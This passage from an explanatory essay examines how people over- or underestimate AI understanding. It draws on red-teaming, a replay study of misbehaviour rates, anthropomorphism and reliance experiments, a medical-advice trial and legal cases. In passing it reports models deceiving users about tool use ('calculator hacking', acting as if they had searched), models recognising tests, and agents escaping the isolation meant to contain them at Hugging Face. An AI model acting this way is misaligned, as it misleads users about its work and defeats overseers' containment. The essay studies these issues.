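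She can also change details that should matter. If she tells the model that the patient has pale skin and low ACTH, its answer should shift toward a problem with the pituitary gland. If it still answers "Addison's disease", it was not using the hormone level as a doctor would. Such changes to the prompt are the closest an outsider can get to the interventions researchers make inside a network. They can show which parts of the prompt affect the answer, but not how the model uses them.

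Testing several abilities shows how far the model's competence extends. She could have the model diagnose a case, explain the diagnosis, predict the next blood result and find a mistake in a colleague's account. Since a model can have one of these abilities without the others, she needs to test the one she intends to rely on, using new, private cases.

Red-teamers search for ways to make a system fail. A single success proves that the system can fail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that finding no failures does not mean the risk is low, since the outcome depends on who the testers are, how many attempts they make and what tools the model can use.

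A developer can estimate how often failures will occur by replaying real conversations. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations up to a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tools. The researchers compared the predicted rates with the rates after release, using about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. When the rate of some misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. The replayed conversations also looked much more like real use than ordinary tests did, which reduces the problem of models recognising tests.

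The predicted rates were less reliable. For GPT-5.4, they were no better on average than assuming each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual figure was 35.2. The researchers attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real set-ups, which better engineering might remove.

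Replay is a poor way to find rare disasters. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about one chance in ten of appearing in a simulation of a million. Replay also shares the weakness of written reasoning, because the graders read that reasoning when they look for deception and similar behaviour. Outsiders can replay public conversations, but their predictions are less accurate. Using chats from 2023 and 2024, Williams and colleagues were right 63.9% of the time when predicting which of two models would do better, compared with 50% for guessing.

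None of these methods measures what people do with the answers. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) criticizes scripted tests for capturing only prompts and responses, and describes usability tests and pilots as useful for local insight. A pilot in a clinic can show whether nurses notice a dangerous dose and whether patients follow the advice. Its results apply most directly to clinics that work the same way. A pilot in which a nurse reads every answer won't show what would happen in a clinic where nobody does.

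## What happens when users assume too much or too little understanding?

A nurse who thinks a chatbot understands a patient's case may give the dose it suggests without checking, while one who thinks it is only autocomplete may ignore a correct warning. Either belief can hurt the patient, whether or not the model understands anything, and testing the model alone will not reveal the danger.

### ELIZA and its readers

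In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described ELIZA, a program that could imitate a psychotherapist. It looked for a keyword in what the user typed, split the sentence by a fixed pattern, and put one of the pieces into a ready-made reply. If someone typed "It seems that you hate me", the program took the text between "you" and "me" and answered "What makes you think I hate you?" It would have done the same with a nonsense verb in place of "hate". If it found no keyword, it printed something like "Please go on".

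Weizenbaum had ELIZA play a therapist because a therapist can seem to know nothing about the world without arousing suspicion. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking, not that he has never heard of boats. ELIZA's users made a similar assumption, and so attributed to the program knowledge and purpose that it lacked. Weizenbaum wrote that ELIZA showed how easily a program can create an illusion of understanding, and perhaps of judgment that deserves to be believed, and he saw "a certain danger" in this.

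Weizenbaum also thought that a program stops seeming magical once someone explains plainly how it works. An experience he recounted in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) casts some doubt on this. His secretary, who had watched him work on ELIZA for months, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. She knew it was a program but still treated the exchange as a private conversation. She may not have thought it understood her, since people also keep their diaries private.

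Bender blames the reader's habit of looking for an author behind the words. In an interview in *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), she adds that readers also assume the text comes from someone accountable for it. That assumption is reasonable for a hospital leaflet but can be wrong for a chatbot's answer, which the patient may be the first person to read.

People still respond this way when they know they are talking to a machine. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with GPT-4o for about four minutes. The researchers told participants that it was a chatbot and instructed the model not to claim human characteristics. Afterwards, 68% rated it as somewhat or completely humanlike, and 75% rated it as conscious.

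The second figure probably overstates what people believed, since many may have rated the chatbot as conscious only because the questionnaire asked about it. When the researchers asked them to explain in their own words why the chatbot had or hadn't seemed human, about a third mentioned how the conversation flowed, nearly a quarter mentioned whether the chatbot understood their point of view, and fewer than one in 200 mentioned consciousness.

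### Explanations, sources and a friendly manner

Whether users follow a model's wrong answers matters more for safety than their opinion of the model. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured this with 308 people, who answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. The researchers prepared Theta's replies beforehand with ChatGPT and Perplexity. They varied whether each reply gave the right answer, included an explanation, and linked to sources.

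Explanations made people more likely to follow Theta's answers, whether right or wrong. Sources also made people more likely to follow right answers, though less so than explanations did, but made them less likely to follow wrong ones. People also followed wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself.

The difference matters because of how a user's accuracy depends on her reliance. On yes-or-no questions, it is

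a · f_right + (1 − a) · (1 − f_wrong)

where a is the share of the model's answers that are right, f_right is the share of its right answers that she follows, and f_wrong is the share of its wrong answers that she follows. Suppose explanations raise both f_right and f_wrong from 60% to 75%. With a model that is right 90% of the time, her accuracy rises from 58% to 70%. With one that is right 30% of the time, as a model might be on trick questions, it falls from 46% to 40%. Sources raise f_right and lower f_wrong, so they help her at any level of accuracy.

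The result for contradictions is less certain. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained one, and the researchers used contradictions that had arisen naturally, so the questions with contradictory explanations may have differed from the others in other ways. Sources also have limits in ordinary use. Kim and colleagues mention an earlier study in which people rarely clicked on the links, and links to irrelevant pages would not help those who did.

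Schimmelpfennig and colleagues tested another 2,400 people in six countries to see whether they trusted a chatbot more when it had a human manner. The most human version had a name and a human emoji, varied the speed of its replies, wrote informally, showed warmth and asked follow-up questions. People rated it about 0.4 points more humanlike than the plainest version on a five-point scale. The researchers measured trust with survey questions and with a game in which people's decisions affected real payments. The human manner did not increase trust everywhere, and a design that increased trust in one country could reduce it in another.

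It also had no significant effect on how intelligent, competent or conscious people thought the chatbot was. This may explain the result, since people could find a chatbot pleasant and still base their trust on how much it seems to know. But the conversations were short and avoided sensitive topics, so the experiment provides little evidence about someone who has confided in a chatbot for months.

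### When the public asks for medical advice

A trial at Oxford found the largest gap between what models can do and what people get from them. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of a patient and asked them to act as if they had fallen ill at home. They had to choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and list the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Bean and colleagues released a first version of the paper in April 2025, and Nature Medicine later published it.

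Three doctors wrote the ten cases and agreed on the best course of action for each. Four other doctors, who had not seen the cases, listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was an internet search or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
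|---|---|---|
| **Models given the full case** | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| **People using those models** | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

People without a language model chose the right course of action about as often as people with one, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66–73% of cases, well below the 95% they achieved alone. This was partly because people left out information. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with only some of the information needed, and the user added more symptoms later in only seven of those.

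An even larger loss came after the model had mentioned the right condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these suggestions were correct. Of the conditions people gave in their final answers, 39% were correct, so people chose hardly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

Some of the fault lay with the models. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Neither user could have known from their own conversation that slightly different wording would reverse the advice.

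Bean and colleagues did not measure what participants believed about the models, so the trial can't show how much of the loss came from false beliefs about understanding. Two participants who explained their choices seemed to have treated the model like a person, and one of them said "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another withheld information to test the model's suggestions. Believing that the model understands might also explain some of the missing symptoms, because a patient who thinks she is talking to something like a doctor may expect it to ask about anything important. This explanation is plausible, but the trial didn't test it.

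Ordinary tests of the models would not have predicted these results. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on exam questions about the relevant conditions while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the corresponding case right. When the researchers replaced the participants with language models playing patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time and did well on different cases than people did.

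The models date from 2024, and stronger ones would presumably do better alone. Their users might not, because more medical knowledge doesn't help a model use a symptom that nobody mentions. A model could respond with questions about symptoms, though, and developers could train it to do so. The cases also described common conditions, so a patient with a rare one, such as Addison's disease, might gain more from a model than these participants did.

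### An airline and the courts

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, a chatbot on Air Canada's website told Moffatt that travellers could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. Moffatt applied after flying, but the airline refused because its policy did not allow claims after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay about 800 Canadian dollars, including fees and interest. As Lin notes, the tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot could be responsible separately from the airline.

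Moffatt did not need to think that the chatbot understood anything, though people often cite the case as an example of too much trust in AI. It was enough to assume that an airline's website would describe the airline's policy correctly, and the tribunal considered that reasonable. The chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another. The airline gave no evidence about how the chatbot worked, and given the date, it may not have used a large language model at all.

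The airline's defence illustrates a different risk of describing software as if it were a person. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* argues that saying a system "decided" something makes responsibility look less clear than saying a company configured, tested and deployed it. The tribunal avoided that mistake, but a customer who accepted the airline's account would have given up the claim.

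In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York lawyer submitted court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. He had asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, and it had replied that the case was real. In 2023 the judge fined him, a colleague and their firm a total of $5,000. The lawyer told the court that he had thought ChatGPT was a kind of search engine and had not realized it could make up cases.

His explanation shows that people can trust a model too much without believing that it has a mind. He took ChatGPT for a search engine, which would have drawn its citations from real documents. Lin cites user studies in which other people also confused generating text with searching for it. Telling the lawyer that ChatGPT was "just a machine" would not have helped, because his mistake was about what kind of machine it was.

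Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a database, AI Hallucination Cases, of decisions in which a court or tribunal dealt with such material. It had passed 500 entries by the end of 2025, many of them involving people who represented themselves. The database includes only inventions that somebody noticed and a court wrote about, so it can't show how often models invent citations or how often lawyers miss them. It does show that the problem continued despite publicity about the New York case.

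According to Lin, some courts responded with orders about "AI use" in general, not specifically about the risk of invented sources. A more useful rule would require lawyers to use a legal database to open every decision they cite. This would work regardless of what software they used or what they thought of it.

### Expecting too little

People who hear that a model is only autocomplete may instead underestimate what it can do. A clinic manager might conclude that it is harmless and connect it to the clinic's e-mail and patient records without restrictions. Lin points out that when a product acts on the model's output, predicting the next token becomes a way of choosing the next action.

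However, the slogan "only autocomplete" could also make a user more careful. If she expects nonsense from the program, she will check its answers or refuse to use it. How reliable she thinks the model is affects how closely she checks its answers, and how capable she thinks it is affects how tightly she restricts it. The slogan lowers both estimates, so it encourages her to check more but restrict less. For safety, she should check the model's answers as if it were unreliable and restrict it as if it were capable.

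There is evidence that even well-informed people expect too little of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. An organisation that bases next year's safeguards on expert forecasts therefore has good reason to leave a margin for faster progress.

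The finding supports only part of the case against the slogan. The experts were forecasting how quickly capabilities would grow, and someone can underestimate that growth while believing that models understand a great deal. The institute also did not show that people with low forecasts guarded their systems less. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were too capable for the measures meant to isolate them, but that can happen even when the measures' designers expect a capable attacker.

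Users who expect too little of a model may also ignore good advice. In the 2024 trial of GPT-4, doctors who could consult the model gained almost nothing from it, although the model did much better on its own. Some probably dismissed correct suggestions, as many participants in Bean and colleagues' Oxford study seem to have done. Low trust alone can't explain the Oxford result, though, because participants in that study also accepted many wrong suggestions.

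### Proposals for better wording

Murray Shanahan advises caution in using words such as "knows", "believes" and "thinks" about language models. People use these words about simpler devices without being misled, but he thinks they find it much harder to resist comparing a fluent model to a person. He recommends that they repeatedly remind themselves how the system works.

In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds suggest that describing a chatbot as playing a character is another way to use everyday words safely. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions, in which a person chooses an object and then answers questions about it. A chatbot may answer without choosing an object, then name one that fits its answers when the other player gives up. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object. It was playing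 the part of someone with an object in mind, but it would be wrong to say that it was "thinking of" the first object it named.

Describing a chatbot as playing a character discourages people from assuming a stable mind behind its answers, and it need not make them complacent. Shanahan and his colleagues warn that a chatbot playing a character who fears for its survival could do as much harm as a person who really felt that fear, if it could act on the world. Readers may still take "playing" to mean "harmless". The description also fits some cases poorly, such as when a model solves a new mathematical problem, because the problem is solved whatever character the model was playing.

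Bender prefers to call chatbots "synthetic text extruding machines". In the 2025 interview, she also says that the verb "to parrot" is a better source for her phrase "stochastic parrot" than the bird, because real parrots have inner lives. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) recommend describing what people use a system to do, often by naming its inputs and outputs. They would ask what a model is "good for" rather than what it is "good at", because "good at" suggests that it has skills.

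Part of this argument comes from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who complained in 1976 about researchers who called the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". He said they should call it "G0034" and see whether they could still convince anyone that it implemented some part of understanding. This is good advice for researchers, who can then look for evidence. The public can learn from the term "synthetic text" how the words were produced, but not how likely they are to be true. The term could also lead people to underrate a model that writes working software or controls other programs.

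Lin replaces general labels with distinctions between a model's training and the finished product, between a distribution and its samples, between competence and agency, and between what the weights store, what the current prompt contains and what the product saves elsewhere. The last distinction is directly useful in medicine, where a patient who thinks a chatbot remembers last week's conversation may not repeat that she takes steroids. If the product hasn't saved that information, the model will answer as if she doesn't take them.

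The sentence "The model understands Addison's disease" would come out differently under each proposal:

| Proposal | Possible wording | What a reader could still get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Role play** | The chatbot plays a doctor who knows about Addison's disease | She may think that acting on its advice is as harmless as watching a play |
| **Describing the use** | Doctors use the program to turn typed notes into a list of possible diagnoses | She may not learn how often the list is wrong |
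| **Lin's distinctions** | This product, which searches a medical database, can suggest the diagnosis but keeps no record of earlier visits | She may assume it works equally well with another database |
| **Reliability on a task** | Given complete notes, it suggested the disease in 90 of 100 test cases | She may expect the same result from her own incomplete description |

Stating reliability for a particular task, as Lin recommends, seems the most useful, because it gives users a reason to check some answers more closely than others. Bender and Inie could accept it if the wording didn't imply that the model has skill. But even a true statement of this kind can mislead. "Names a relevant condition in 95% of cases" was true of Bean and colleagues' models, but it would have given patients a very false idea of how well they would do using them. A label for patients should therefore give a figure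 from tests with patients.

### Does the wording change what people do?

Critics of human-like language usually assume that it makes people trust AI too much. Inie, Druga and colleagues, including Bender, tested this assumption in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024). They gave 954 people descriptions of pairs of imaginary products, such as two apps for health diagnosis. In each pair, one description used human-like words and the other avoided them, and the researchers varied which product got which. Asked which product they would trust more for their own use, people picked the one with the human-like description in 2,544 of 4,985 choices (51%), which is not significantly different from half. Human-like wording seemed to increase trust in a few products, such as personal assistants, and to make no consistent difference for most.

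Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, used longer texts and asked about broader opinions. They had 815 people in the United States read seven or eight pages about AI. One version said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, they answered questions about who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether humans might lose control of it, whether it will replace doctors, and whether safety testing works.

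The researchers compared the two explanations of their data with a Bayes factor,

BF = P(data | the wording has an effect) / P(data | it has none)

so a value below 1 favours no effect. When they combined texts about language models with texts about recommendation systems, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other. A separate group read articles about the dangers of AI. Their confidence in safety testing fell, with a Bayes factor of about 37 in favour of a real change. Reading could therefore change people's minds within one session, but what the text claimed mattered more than whether it used human-like words.

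These are good reasons to doubt that one article that uses the word "thinks" does much harm. Years of such articles might still have an effect, as Hou and colleagues acknowledge, and small changes in opinion could matter across a large population. How a chatbot describes itself may also affect people differently than an article does. In *CompanionSim* (2026), people liked chatbots less and had less confidence in them when the chatbots mentioned being an AI, so companies that want people to enjoy their products have a reason to keep such reminders rare.

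None of these experiments tested whether describing a model differently changes how often people follow its wrong answers. Inie and colleagues asked which product people would trust, and Hou and colleagues asked for opinions. Kim and colleagues did measure reliance, but they varied the content of the answers, not the description of the model. Researchers could test the effect of the description by telling one group that Theta "understands medical questions", telling another that it "generates text from statistical patterns", and giving a third its error rate on similar questions. They could then count how often each group followed the same wrong answers and rejected the same right ones. Without such an experiment, the claim that better wording would prevent overreliance is plausible but untested.
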